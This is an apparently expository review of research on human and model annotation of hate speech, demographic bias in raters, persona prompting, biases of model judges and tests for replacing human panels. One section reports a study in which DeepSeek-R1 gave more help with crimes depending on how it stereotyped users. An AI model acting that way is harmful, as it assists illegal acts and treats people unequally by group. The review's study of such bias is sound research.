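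It is less clear which way the ratings shift than where on the scale they shift. Hopkins (1976), in *Category Width or Vocabulary Exhaustion*, had 212 Black and 184 white students in the South judge statements that were anti-Black, pro-Black or in favour of equality. The Black students rated the equality statements as much more favourable to Black people than the white students did. Hovland and Sherif's judges had shifted the other way, rating middling statements as more unfavourable. One possible reason for the difference is that equality was close to what many Black students wanted, so they had no reason to reject those statements. Hopkins preferred a different theory, in which judges fit the scale to the range of opinions they have in mind, so the same number means different things to different people.

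Model scores are hardest to check in the middle of the scale. When a model and a panel disagree about a backhanded compliment, the model may be applying a standard that people outside the panel share, whereas if they disagree about a death threat, one of them is probably wrong.

### Identity and politics among today's annotators

Giorgi and colleagues looked for such differences in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, using about 136,000 labels from more than 8,000 annotators. For posts about each target group, they compared the labels from one group of annotators at a time, such as atheists, with everyone else's labels for the same posts. Of 1,950 pairings of an annotator group with a target group, 900 (46%) showed a significant difference.

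Their main measure describes which way the disagreements go:

I = (more hateful − less hateful) / (more hateful + less hateful)

The measure is based on how often the group chose a more hateful label than the others did and how often it chose a less hateful one. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is 0 if the two are equally common. For men rating posts about gay people it was 0.74, which means men chose the more hateful label in 87 of every 100 disagreements.

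That result doesn't fit the common assumption that people are most sensitive to attacks on their own group. Giorgi and colleagues tested this assumption and found only a mild tendency. In 10 of 29 cases, annotators rated hate against their own group as significantly more hateful than others did, and in 6 they rated it as significantly less hateful. Age had a more consistent effect. Teenagers and young adults generally flagged less than middle-aged and older annotators, perhaps because younger people are more used to the language of social media. Religious annotators also tended to flag more, while atheists and people with doctorates tended to flag less.

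Political views have a less clear effect in these data. Annotators who called themselves extremely liberal did not differ significantly from the rest for any target group. Giorgi and colleagues cite earlier work by Maarten Sap and others in which annotators' beliefs, as well as their identities, affected how toxic they found a text.

Most of the differences were mild. Giorgi and colleagues measured only how groups differ, although they call the differences biases. If older people flag more than younger people, the data can't show which group is right.

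### What averaging hides

Suppose ten people rate a comment about Muslims from 1 to 5 for hostility. Eight non-Muslims give it a 2 and two Muslims give it a 5, so the average is 2.6. A second comment gets four 2s and six 3s, which also averages 2.6. The second average is close to everyone's rating, but the first is far below the 5 that both Muslims gave. A model that scores both comments 2.6 would still appear to match the panel perfectly.

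The first average also depends on who is recruited. With five Muslims and five non-Muslims, it would be 3.5, even if neither group's opinion changed. A majority vote is even less informative, because the comment would get a 2 whether the panel had six non-Muslims or eight.

In Thurstone's method, if judges place a statement at widely different points on the scale, the researcher considers it ambiguous and drops it. Hinckley removed ambiguous statements even before the sorting began, while taking care to keep enough neutral ones. A scale built this way can look independent of its judges partly because the statements they would have disagreed about have been removed.

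Publishing the average for each group of raters alongside the overall average would avoid most of these problems. This requires enough raters in each group, but a typical comment in the hate speech corpus has only about four raters in total.

### Whose ratings do models match?

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, March 2025) tests whether models agree more with some demographic groups than with others. It uses four English datasets that record who gave each rating. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled the texts using three differently worded prompts, producing 75,223 labels.

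For each annotator's rating of each text, the researchers recorded whether the model had given exactly the same answer. They then fitted a logistic regression for every combination of model and dataset:

log [P(agree) / P(disagree)] = b₀ + b₁ × entropy + b₂ × prompt + b₃ × gender + b₄ × race + b₅ × education

Entropy measures how much people disagreed about the text. For a question with two possible answers, entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when they split evenly. The regression includes entropy so that it compares annotators on equally contentious texts. The coefficients b₃, b₄ and b₅ show whether the model agreed more with one group than with another.

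The table shows whether the models agreed more or less with each group than with everyone else. Some of the differences for politeness were not statistically significant.

| Dataset | Texts | Men | White annotators | College-educated annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media posts | 299 | Less | Less | Less |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | Less (GPT-4o mini only) | More | Less |
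| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | Less | More | More |
| Toxicity of Wikipedia comments | 2,095 | More | Not recorded | No clear difference |

No group's ratings are closest to the models' scores in every dataset. The two toxicity datasets are the best to compare, because both used yes-or-no ratings of toxicity. The models agreed less with men in one and more with men in the other, and a fixed preference in the models could not produce both results. Within a dataset, the three models also tended to agree more with the same group, so Brown and colleagues suspect that the differences come from the texts or from the people who rated them.

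The differences were small as well. The estimated probabilities of agreement lay between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 means equal agreement with both groups. These figures appear to be converted regression coefficients. If so, the largest one means the odds of agreement were about 1.2 times as high for one group as for the other, so a model that matched 70% of one group's ratings would match about 74% of the other's.

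The more the annotators disagreed about a text, the less often the model matched any one of them, and this effect was much larger than that of any demographic trait. Part of it is unavoidable, because a single answer can't match people who gave different ones.

Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups "is not a substantial concern" when models annotate data. For statements about stigmatised groups, that conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers compared only men with everyone else, White people with everyone else, and people with a college education with those without one. If a model agreed unusually often with Asian annotators and unusually rarely with Black ones, the two could cancel out within the non-White group. The researchers did not test political views. They also counted a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the annotator had answered 5,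 so the results don't show whether the models rated texts higher or lower than a group did.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

People's ratings differ by group in nearly half of all pairings, yet models agree about equally with every group. These findings can both be true because Giorgi and colleagues separated the posts by target group and Brown and colleagues did not. For example, a model might match 80% of religious annotators' labels for comments about Muslims and 70% of their labels for comments about gay people, with the figures reversed for non-religious annotators. If there were equal numbers of each kind of comment, the model would match 75% of each group's labels overall, and a regression that pooled the comments would show no difference in agreement between the two groups.

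In an earlier study, published in 2023, Sebastin Santy and others concluded that datasets and models align mostly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. Brown and colleagues used the 299 social media posts from that study as their first dataset, but found less agreement with White and college-educated annotators. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Santy's team also covered a second task, judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable, and tested older systems, including specialised hate speech detectors. They correlated a system's output with each group's average rating, whereas Brown and colleagues counted exact matches with individuals. Brown and colleagues also changed the prompt to ask about toxicity, because the original study had used different definitions for people and models. Since the tilt disappeared when the models, the measure and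 the prompt changed, it is not a stable property of language models in general.

The evidence of a tilt is stronger when models give opinions. Giorgi and colleagues cite several studies in which models leaned left on subjects such as immigration and gun control. They also cite a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and others that found models' opinions differed substantially from those of many American demographic groups. But the models were answering questions about what they agreed with, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would rate hostility.

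### Asking a model to be somebody else

A persona is a description in the prompt that tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person. If personas worked well, a researcher could imitate a mixed panel by running one model many times with different personas, and could see how people who are hard to recruit would judge a comment.

Giorgi and colleagues tried this with the 136,000 labels from the hate speech corpus. For each label, they gave Solar, an open model with 10.7 billion parameters, the annotator's age, gender, race, religion and other recorded traits, and asked it to label the same post. The personas mostly left the model's labels unchanged. Only 65 of the 1,950 pairings showed a significant difference, compared with 900 for the real annotators.

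When a persona changed the labels, it seldom changed them in the right way. In the 36 pairings where both the people and their simulated counterparts differed significantly from everyone else, the correlation between the human and simulated values of I was −0.105. With so few pairings, this rules out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one. Three other small models gave similar results.

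For posts about bisexual people, the simulated Christians' labels differed from the other personas' labels in 27% of cases, and in about 92% of those cases the simulated Christians rated the post as less hateful. A researcher without real Christian annotators might report this as a finding about Christians, when it may only reflect the model's stereotype of them.

Personas based on personality had larger effects, but these were no more realistic. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, used the 16 types of the Myers–Briggs test, a popular questionnaire that many psychologists consider unreliable. They first asked 293 people at a university to judge 20 texts. People of the "feeling" types generally called more of the texts hate speech than people of the "thinking" types. In the four small models they tested, thinking-type personas, rather than feeling-type ones,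 raised the model's confidence that a text was hateful.

Two of these types, ENFP and ESFP, differ by one letter. People of both types called between 60% and 68% of the survey texts hate speech. When Qwen2.5-7B answered as each type, its two sets of labels differed on 63% of the tweets in a large collection. As an ESFP, it leaned towards "yes" for every tweet. The survey had only about 18 people per type, so its averages are rough, but nothing in it suggests a gap of that size.

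The choice of texts may partly explain why personality changed the labels so much while demographic traits changed them so little. Yuan and colleagues used only texts that people had already classed as hateful or offensive, and a small influence can change the label on such texts from "no" to "yes". The corpus that Giorgi and colleagues used also contains friendly comments, which a model is unlikely to label as hateful under any persona.

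A persona can still bring a model slightly closer to individual raters on some tasks. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hu and Collier in which personal traits explained less than 10% of the variation in people's annotations, but adding them to the prompt made a model's predictions significantly more accurate. The hate speech results, however, give no reason to expect a persona to reproduce how a particular group sees attacks on another. Giorgi and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues tested models with at most about 11 billion parameters. Larger models might do better, but a researcher would need real ratings from the group to find out.

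### Personas in Bangla

There is less evidence for languages other than English. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. Each prompt gave the model an identity, such as "Female" or "Journalist", and the researchers counted how often the label changed when they replaced that identity with its opposite, such as "Not Journalist".

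With the comments unchanged, switching between "Female" and "Not Female" changed only 0.86% of the labels from Qwen 2.5 7B, while switching between "Journalist" and "Not Journalist" changed 31.45% of those from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most researchers would expect the journalist detail to have little effect. Larger models' labels were not reliably more stable than those of smaller models.

Hasan and colleagues treat any change in a model's labels with its persona as bias, so their ideal model would give the same labels under every persona. Giorgi and colleagues would count that as a failure to imitate people. The right standard depends on the purpose, because a moderator wants one rule for everyone, while a researcher simulating a panel wants the variation that real people would show. A model that changes its labels in ways no human group does meets neither standard.

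A steady model can also be wrong. Qwen's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only slightly above 0.41 for the "Female" identity. The task was hard because the models had to choose among six labels, and the researchers had deliberately made several overlap, such as "Offensive" and "Harmful". Scores rose when the researchers removed some labels. So a low F1 score here doesn't mean a model can't recognise hate in Bangla, although models in MultiSoc-4D did miss most hateful Bangla posts.

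None of the 17 models reached the study's "human-like" category. Reaching it would show only that a model's labels resemble those of three graduate students, whose majority vote determined the correct labels. The study also had 55 people from varied backgrounds label 100 of the comments to set the thresholds for its categories. Comparing each model's labels with those of the women and the men in this group, or the Muslims and the Hindus, would begin to show whose judgements its labels match in Bangla. Most of the models are from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison should include current ones too.

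## Which biases appear when models judge other models' answers about social groups?

A bias audit tests whether a model treats people differently because of the group they belong to. Older audits compared the probabilities a model assigned to two prepared sentences, or had it pick from a few fixed answers. They needed no judge because a simple program could count the results. These formats are becoming less useful. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* reports that almost all models of the Llama 2 generation already scored above 90% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. The formats are also very different from how people use chatbots.

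CAB, the benchmark introduced in that study, contains 405 realistic questions, each in versions that differ only in the user's sex, race or religion. In one question, a start-up co-founder asks for an email proposing how to split the shares. Grok 4 proposed 40% and the final say on key matters for a male co-founder, but equal shares of 33% and a role in team building for a female one.

To find such differences, the study used GPT-5-mini to read and judge the answers. Each of the nine models answered every version three times, producing about 4,000 answers per model and some ten million words in total. Judging all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to the religion questions cost about $0.30, compared with about $8 to produce them.

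The judge model sees the answers for all the groups together and gives four scores, which the study combines into one:

overall score = B × (1 − R/5) × (1 − A/5) × (1 − F/2)

B is the strength of the bias, R is how relevant the group is to the question, and A is how openly the answers acknowledge the bias, each scored from 1 to 5. F is 1 if the difference arises because the model refused to answer for one of the groups, and 0 otherwise.

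Suppose an answer mentions that people often expect mothers to handle childcare, then advises against that assumption. If the judge gives it B = 4 and R = 1 and recognises the acknowledgement (A = 4), the score is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64. If the judge misses the acknowledgement (A = 1), the score is 4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.56, four times as high. No later step in the audit corrects this error, so it carries into the results. GPT-5-mini's scores also determined which questions were candidates for the benchmark, although the researchers checked every question by hand before including it.

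### Position

Position bias is a judge's preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. It can distort comparisons between answers, but not the score of an answer the judge sees alone.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured it with four model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A family is a set of related models that one developer releases in several sizes. A judge from each family compared every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 general requests, in both orders:

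194 requests × 6 pairings × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgements

The judges chose the answer shown first 77.8% of the time. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs, ranging from 42.1% for the Qwen judge to 78.8% for the Gemma judge.

A judge that can hardly tell two answers apart will sometimes reverse itself when their order is swapped. If it picks the answer it prefers with probability p in either order, it reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p). This is never more than 0.5, so indecision can't explain Gemma's 78.8% reversal rate. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q reverses itself whenever it picks the same position twice, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². To reach 78.8%, q must be about 0.88. The Llama and Qwen judges reversed themselves in fewer than half of pairs, which could reflect either indecision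 or a milder position bias.

An audit that used Gemma as the judge and always showed the Christian user's answer first would find that Christians get better advice, even if the answers were equally good. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes with the order. This removes the false advantage, but it also hides any real difference between the two answers. With Gemma as judge, almost four comparisons in five would end as ties.

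These judges date from 2024, but Norman and colleagues found a strong dependence on order in the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Order could also affect an audit like CAB. Its judge gives scores instead of picking a winner, but it reads the groups' answers side by side, so it is worth checking whether the scores change when the groups are reordered.

### Favouring one's own family

A judge may prefer answers from its own model family. This is hard to measure, because that family may simply write better answers.

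In Awuni and colleagues' data, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of the available points (one for a win and half for a tie) and gave other families' answers 46% on average. The Yi judge scored Yi's answers no higher than the rest. But the other three judges also scored Qwen's answers highly and Yi's lowest, so these results don't show on their own that the Qwen judge is biased or that the Yi judge is fair.

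The table shows the share of points that each family's answers received. The last two columns give favouritism in percentage points, measured in two ways.

| Family | From its own judge | From the other three judges | Own answers minus rivals' answers, same judge | Own judge minus other judges, same answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 6 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 0 | 7.6 |
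| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 6 | 3.4 |

When measured properly, the Yi judge favours its own model family as much as the Qwen judge does. Its bias looks like fairness because it raises weak answers' scores to the average.

The algebra shows why the two measures differ. Awuni and colleagues write the share of points that judge j gives to family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

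where b_c is how good the family's answers are in the eyes of all the judges, and γ_jc is whatever this judge adds or takes away for this family. With four families, comparing a judge's support for its own family f with its support for the rivals gives (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff), which mixes quality with favouritism. Keeping the answers fixed and comparing the judges gives (4/3)γ_ff, because b_f is the same for every judge and cancels out. (The factor is 4/3 because the deviations add up to zero, so the other three average −1/3 of the family's own.)

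The average lift was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular ranking of models, eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were smaller than 6.7 points. The ranking measures something slightly different, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the size. The estimate varied considerably, falling to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge and ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 across 72 variants of the analysis.

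Differences in answer quality do not seem to explain why model judges favour answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues had two annotators compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Accounting for the annotators' verdicts barely changed the effect of family, with the coefficient rising from 0.370 to 0.382. However, the annotators agreed only moderately, on 266 pairs, so they may have missed some differences in quality.

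Familiarity is a better explanation. These judges gave the tokens in answers from their own model family a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for answers from other families. Adding this difference to the analysis reduced the effect of family by 61%. This doesn't prove that judges score text higher because it is predictable, since something else could make an answer both predictable and good. Testing that would require an experiment that varies predictability while keeping quality the same.

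Awuni and colleagues cite two studies that found own-family bias even when judges scored answers one at a time or against a rubric instead of comparing them.

Favouritism towards related models is a concern for CAB, because GPT-5-mini judged GPT-5's answers. On questions about sex, GPT-5 had the lowest average bias score of the nine models (1.41 on a scale from 1 to 5), followed by Claude Sonnet 4 (1.50), but the gap between them is about as large as the sampling error. Claude scored lower than GPT-5 on race (1.47 against 1.66) and religion (1.43 against 1.48), which would be unlikely if GPT-5-mini's scoring strongly favoured GPT-5.

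The study also had Claude Sonnet 4 rejudge all the answers to the questions about sex. The two judges differed little, and if anything GPT-5-mini gave slightly lower bias scores. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-5-mini doesn't exaggerate bias, but a judge that favours its own family would be too lenient. As with the Yi judge, testing for that means checking whether GPT-5-mini is more lenient than Claude towards GPT-5 in particular. Claude was also ranked, so a judge from a family with no model in the ranking would be a cleaner check.

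### Length, and labels on the answer

Length can affect both the score of a single answer and the outcome of a comparison. Longer answers often contain more information, so there is some reason for a judge trained on people's preferences to treat length as a sign of quality. Favouring a longer answer is a bias when the extra words add nothing.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model add a few explanatory phrases to answers without changing their meaning. Llama-3.1-8B then scored the answers from 1 to 10. The padding raised its scores by an average of 0.16 points across nine sets of questions. On the two sets about social matters, BBQ and SocialMaze, the gains were 0.12 and 0.07, small enough that they could be noise. Because the additions were deliberately slight, the result doesn't show how scores change when one answer is twice as long as another.

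Answer length also matters in a bias audit because a longer answer gives the model more chances to treat two groups differently and the judge more chances to notice. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the shortest answers in CAB, often around 200 words, while some models averaged up to 500 on some questions. Claude's brevity may explain part of its good result. Auditors could test this by asking every model for answers of the same length.

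Labels attached to an answer had much larger effects than padding. Xu and colleagues left some answers unchanged and added a note about the author's social group or other reviewers' opinions. The table shows the average change in Llama-3.1-8B's scores.

| Note added to the answer | All nine sets | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers found it unhelpful | −1.56 | −1.75 |
| Most reviewers found it helpful | −0.46 | −0.43 |
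| The author belongs to a disliked group | −0.94 | −2.03 |
| The author belongs to a well-regarded group | −0.19 | −0.50 |

Even the flattering notes lowered the scores, possibly because the judge was marking answers down for containing an odd and irrelevant remark. If so, the fairest measure of the group's effect on BBQ is the score difference between the disliked and the well-regarded group. That difference is about 1.5 points, which is still large on a scale from 1 to 10.

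Some of this may not be bias. A sensible reader would also think less of an answer that 87% of reviewers found unhelpful, and might reasonably distrust advice on social questions from "an extremist", the example Xu and colleagues give of a disliked group. The result doesn't show that the judge would mark down an author for being Muslim or having schizophrenia.

All seven judge models in the study gave lower scores after unfavourable changes, with average drops ranging from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favourable changes had little effect overall.

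Audits about social groups are unusually exposed to this problem because the material names the group. When a user writes "I'm Muslim" in the question, the group's name alone could influence the judge's score. An identity swap would test for this by having the judge score the same answer under two group names. The CAB researchers ran a similar check on people, showing 75 online workers a pair of identical summaries, and 26 of them failed to say that the summaries were the same.

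### Inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also looked at what happens inside three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B) when a label changes a score. Each layer of a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers recorded the hidden states for the same answer with and without a label and took the difference. For each kind of label, they averaged these differences over many answers whose scores had clearly changed to get a direction v.

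They then altered the hidden state h at one layer while the model was judging, and let the remaining layers run as usual:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the change. When the researchers added the direction for an unfavourable label to an answer without a label, the score changed as if the label had been there, and when they subtracted it from an answer with the label, the score returned almost to its original level. A random direction of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the changes in score.

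The direction for one kind of label worked less than half as well on a different kind, but still about three to four times as well as a random direction. So the biases have something in common inside the model, but they are not a single general tendency to mark answers down. Removing one would probably leave much of the others in place.

The experiment shows that the judge uses this information when it scores, but it can't show that the use is unfair. A direction for "an extremist wrote this" may represent only that fact, and people must decide whether the fact should count. Xu and colleagues also note that the model may have other internal routes to the same score.

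A simple formula predicted which answers would lose at least one point because of a label, using the position of the judge's hidden states along these directions. On three sets of questions that weren't used to build it, including BBQ and SocialMaze, the formula ranked an affected answer above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 63% for a language model that read only the text. An auditor could use the formula to flag answers for a person to check, but this requires access to the judge's hidden states, which companies don't provide for models such as GPT-5-mini.

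### Hate speech written by models

Most of these measurements come from general requests, school subjects and science. Studies that compared a model judge with people on the same material provide better evidence for judgements about social groups.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* collected 16,524 texts about 34 identity groups from nine models. This was too many to label by hand, so GPT-5-mini sorted them into hate, non-hate and refusals. On HateBench, an older collection labelled by people, GPT-5-mini matched the human labels on 86.4% of texts, and most of its errors were labelling texts as hate when people had not.

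The judge caught 91.8% of the hateful texts, and 81.7% of its flags were right. If we divide the first figure by the second, we get 1.12, so an audit based on these labels would report 12% more hate speech than people found. The researchers labelled a sample of 900 of the new texts by hand, and the same calculation gives an excess of 17% there.

The excess varies between models, so an audit could rank them incorrectly. GPT-5-mini disagreed with people on 6% of the older texts by GPT-3.5 and on 29% of those by OPT, an older and much smaller model from Meta. In the new sample, the figure for OPT was 36%, mostly harmless texts that the judge labelled hateful, while there were no disagreements on texts by GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS. OPT sometimes writes nonsense, and some models swear without attacking anybody, which may lead the judge to mislabel their texts. An audit would then make OPT look more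 hateful than it is and exaggerate how much newer models have improved.

Accuracy also depended on the group. The judge's F1 score was 0.96 for texts about Christians, but 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people. F1 tends to be lower when hateful texts are rarer, so some of the gap may come from the mix of texts. Even so, a researcher who uses this judge to compare hate against Christians with hate against Asian people would have a less accurate measurement for Asian people.

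### Biased advice

The CAB researchers compared GPT-5-mini's bias scores with ratings from the 47 online workers left after they removed careless ones. People's average ratings rose with the model's scores. The model differed from a person about as much as two people rating the same question differed from each other, so it behaved much like another rater.

People's bias scores covered a narrower range than the judge's, being higher where the judge gave low scores and lower where it gave high ones. Regression to the mean alone would produce some of this, because the researchers grouped the questions by the judge's score. If they had grouped them by the people's scores, the judge might well have seemed to have the narrower range.

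The workers also saw summaries instead of the full answers, which were too long for a survey. A language model had condensed the answers into about six bullet points per group, which removed much of the wording. As a result, the workers mostly couldn't notice if a model wrote warmly to men and coolly to women, though the judge could. Differences in tone were one of the most common kinds of bias in the answers about men and women, so the check supports the judge better on the content of advice than on its tone. Showing people a few complete answers would also test the judge on tone.

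### Replies to hate speech

Counterspeech means replying to a hateful post to challenge it, rather than removing the post. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) tested whether 12 open models could replace experts in assessing such replies. The experts had scored up to 1,400 human-written replies on each of four criteria: relevance (1,389 replies), coherence, aggressiveness and whether somebody could post the reply unedited. A judge of model-written counterspeech would face the same task.

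The models' scores agreed only weakly with human scores, with a highest weighted kappa of 0.19 across 144 combinations of model, prompt and quality. The models were better at ranking the replies than at scoring them. For aggressiveness, Mixtral 8×22B reached a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.43 but a kappa of only 0.07. Four of the models nearly always gave a score of 1, which makes them useless as judges.

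This is partly because the experts' scores varied so little. About 95% of their coherence scores were 1 or 2 out of 5, and it is hard for any rater to agree closely on differences that small. The models also all date from around 2024 and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so newer judges may do better.

The result for "could somebody post this?" is harder to excuse. No model's scores agreed with the experts' scores more than random scores might have. Yet when OLMo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B chose the more suitable of two replies, their kappa with each other reached 0.75. The two models evidently share a standard for good replies that differs from the experts' standard.

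Alali and colleagues also tested whether a judge does better by scoring replies separately or by choosing between them. Over all the models, neither method was significantly better. For coherence, though, Qwen 2.5 72B agreed with the experts more when its preferences were derived from separate scores (a kappa of 0.35) than when it compared the replies directly (0.25). One possible reason is position bias, which can't affect replies that the model sees one at a time. Another is that the experts' preferences also came from separate scores, which gave that method an advantage.

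Agreement also varied between target groups, but without a pattern. OLMo's ρ for coherence was 0.49 for replies defending Black people and 0.23 for those defending immigrants, while the groups ranked differently on other qualities.

### Warmth and competence

Psychologists often describe stereotypes along two dimensions, warmth (how friendly and honest a group seems) and competence (how able and confident it seems). *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses these dimensions to study the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers. It examines whether the model gives more help with crimes to users from groups it portrays as cold or incapable.

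A judge looked for these portrayals by marking each trait as present (+1), denied (−1) or not mentioned (0), counting only general claims about the group. For example, "They may not know the law well" counted, but a remark that a particular user had planned a kidnapping well did not. The researchers replaced the group's name with a placeholder before the judge saw the text, so the name couldn't influence the rating. Auditors checking for biased advice could do the same wherever the answer still makes sense without the name.

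Three candidate judges rated passages that two trained people had also rated. The table shows how often each judge gave the same rating as the people.

| Judge | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.5% | 65.2% |
| o3-mini | 83.6% | 73.0% |

Using Gemini's ratings, the researchers found that a group's supposed competence made a difference to how much illegal help it received. If GPT-4o had been the judge, more than a third of the competence ratings would have been wrong. Random errors of that size usually hide a connection, so the researchers might have concluded that supposed competence made no difference.

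In the same study, GPT-4o was over 96% accurate at deciding whether an answer had given illegal help, so a model's accuracy on one question about a text doesn't guarantee its accuracy on another question about similar texts.

Gemini's figures probably overstate its accuracy somewhat. Wang and colleagues started with 300 passages but kept only those on which both people agreed, which removed the hardest cases. In the full study, the judge had to rate hard cases too. Passages that mention no trait are also easy to get right, and if they were common, a judge could reach high accuracy by answering 0 most of the time. Reporting accuracy separately for passages that contain a stereotype would show how well the judge detects them.

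## When can model scores stand in for a human panel?

There is no general rule for how highly a model's scores must correlate with a panel's before the model can replace the panel. People also disagree with the average of their own panel, so even a correlation of 0.6 might be as good as another person would achieve. Recent tests of whether models can replace panels therefore compare the model with individual people who rated the same items.

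### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a model would do as well as a person when researchers need another rater. The test requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

1. The people and the model rate the items independently.
2. The researcher sets one person aside, say Ana, and measures how well Ana's rating of each item matches the other people's ratings. For categories, this is the share of them who gave the same answer. For numbers, it depends on the distance between the ratings.
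3. The researcher measures in the same way how well the model's ratings match those of the other people.
4. The researcher counts the share of items on which the model did at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
5. A t-test checks whether the model's share is significantly higher than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε. If it is, the model beats Ana.
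6. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

The allowance, ε, exists because a model's ratings are much cheaper than human ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for replacing online workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.

Suppose the model and Ana tie on 70 of 100 comments, the model does better on 12 and Ana does better on 18. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 0.82 and Ana's is 0.88, a gap of 0.06. If ε is 0.1, the observed gap is within the allowance, but 100 comments are too few to rule out a true gap of more than 0.1 (p = 0.23), so the model doesn't count as beating Ana. If ε is 0.2, the model does count as beating her (p = 0.006).

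The result therefore depends on the choice of ε, which is a judgement about costs. Calderon and colleagues tested four models at different values of ε. The models failed on nearly every dataset when ε was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every one when it was above 0.3. A researcher should choose ε before seeing the ratings.

With the suggested values, at least one of six models from 2024 passed on nine of the ten datasets. Results also varied by question within a dataset. In one dataset, experts answered ten questions about replies to queer teenagers who had asked for support. Every model passed on whether a reply was sensitive, but none passed on four of the other questions. A researcher who uses the ten hate speech questions should likewise test each one separately.

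### How a useless model can pass

When most items belong in one category, ties can let a model pass the test without identifying any hateful comments. Suppose three people agree that 95 of 100 comments are harmless and five are hateful, and a model labels all 100 harmless. It ties with each person on 95 comments and loses on five, so the gap is 0.05. With an ε of 0.1, the test counts the model as beating all three people (p = 0.012 each time), so the model passes.

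Calderon and colleagues found a real case of this. Experts had given 89% of a set of summaries the top score for consistency with the original article. Mistral-7B, the weakest model in the study, passed on consistency because it also gave the top score most of the time. They correct for this by weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. In the invented example, the five hateful comments together then count as much as the 95 harmless ones, so the model's share falls to 50% and it fails.

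A harder problem is that the test favours models that side with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the ratings are categories, a model that always gives the majority answer gets the highest possible score. Yet they point out that in hate speech work, often only one annotator, frequently from an under-represented group, recognises that a comment is offensive. They suggest giving more weight to such annotators, or to comments that even one person flagged. Either change makes the test fairer to minority views, but the researcher has to decide in advance whose ratings should count for more.

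### Replacing one rating in three

The alternative annotator test works only if each person rates many of the same items. It therefore can't be used on much crowdsourced data, including the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, where thousands of people each rated a few comments. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement.

The test draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's rating. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human ratings and for the mixed ones, and repeats this 300 times with new samples. The model passes if alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − the all-human alpha) in at least 95% of the repetitions.

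None of the 11 models tested on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus passed. The human panel's alpha was 0.53, so the mixed panel's alpha could be lower by at most 0.1 × (1 − 0.53), or about 0.05. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and a few examples in the prompt, the mixed panel reached 0.51, a drop of only about 0.02. Gemini failed only because 300 comments left too much uncertainty, so a larger sample might reverse the result.

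With GPT-5.6 Luna, agreement in the mixed panel was only 0.42. Two of the three pairs of ratings in that panel include the model, and the third is between two people, who agree at about 0.53. If the model uses each category about as often as people do, its agreement with a single person, x, is given by (0.53 + 2x)/3 ≈ 0.42, so x is about 0.37. Luna would therefore be a clearly worse addition to this panel than another online worker.

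The test seems to work well where right answers exist. On photographs with known labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But the test can't detect errors that the model and the people share, because a model that repeats the panel's mistakes agrees with the panel.

Passing the test also means little when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations where people's alpha was below 0.05, a model that answered at random passed between 62% and 92% of the time. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if people's alpha is at least 0.2.

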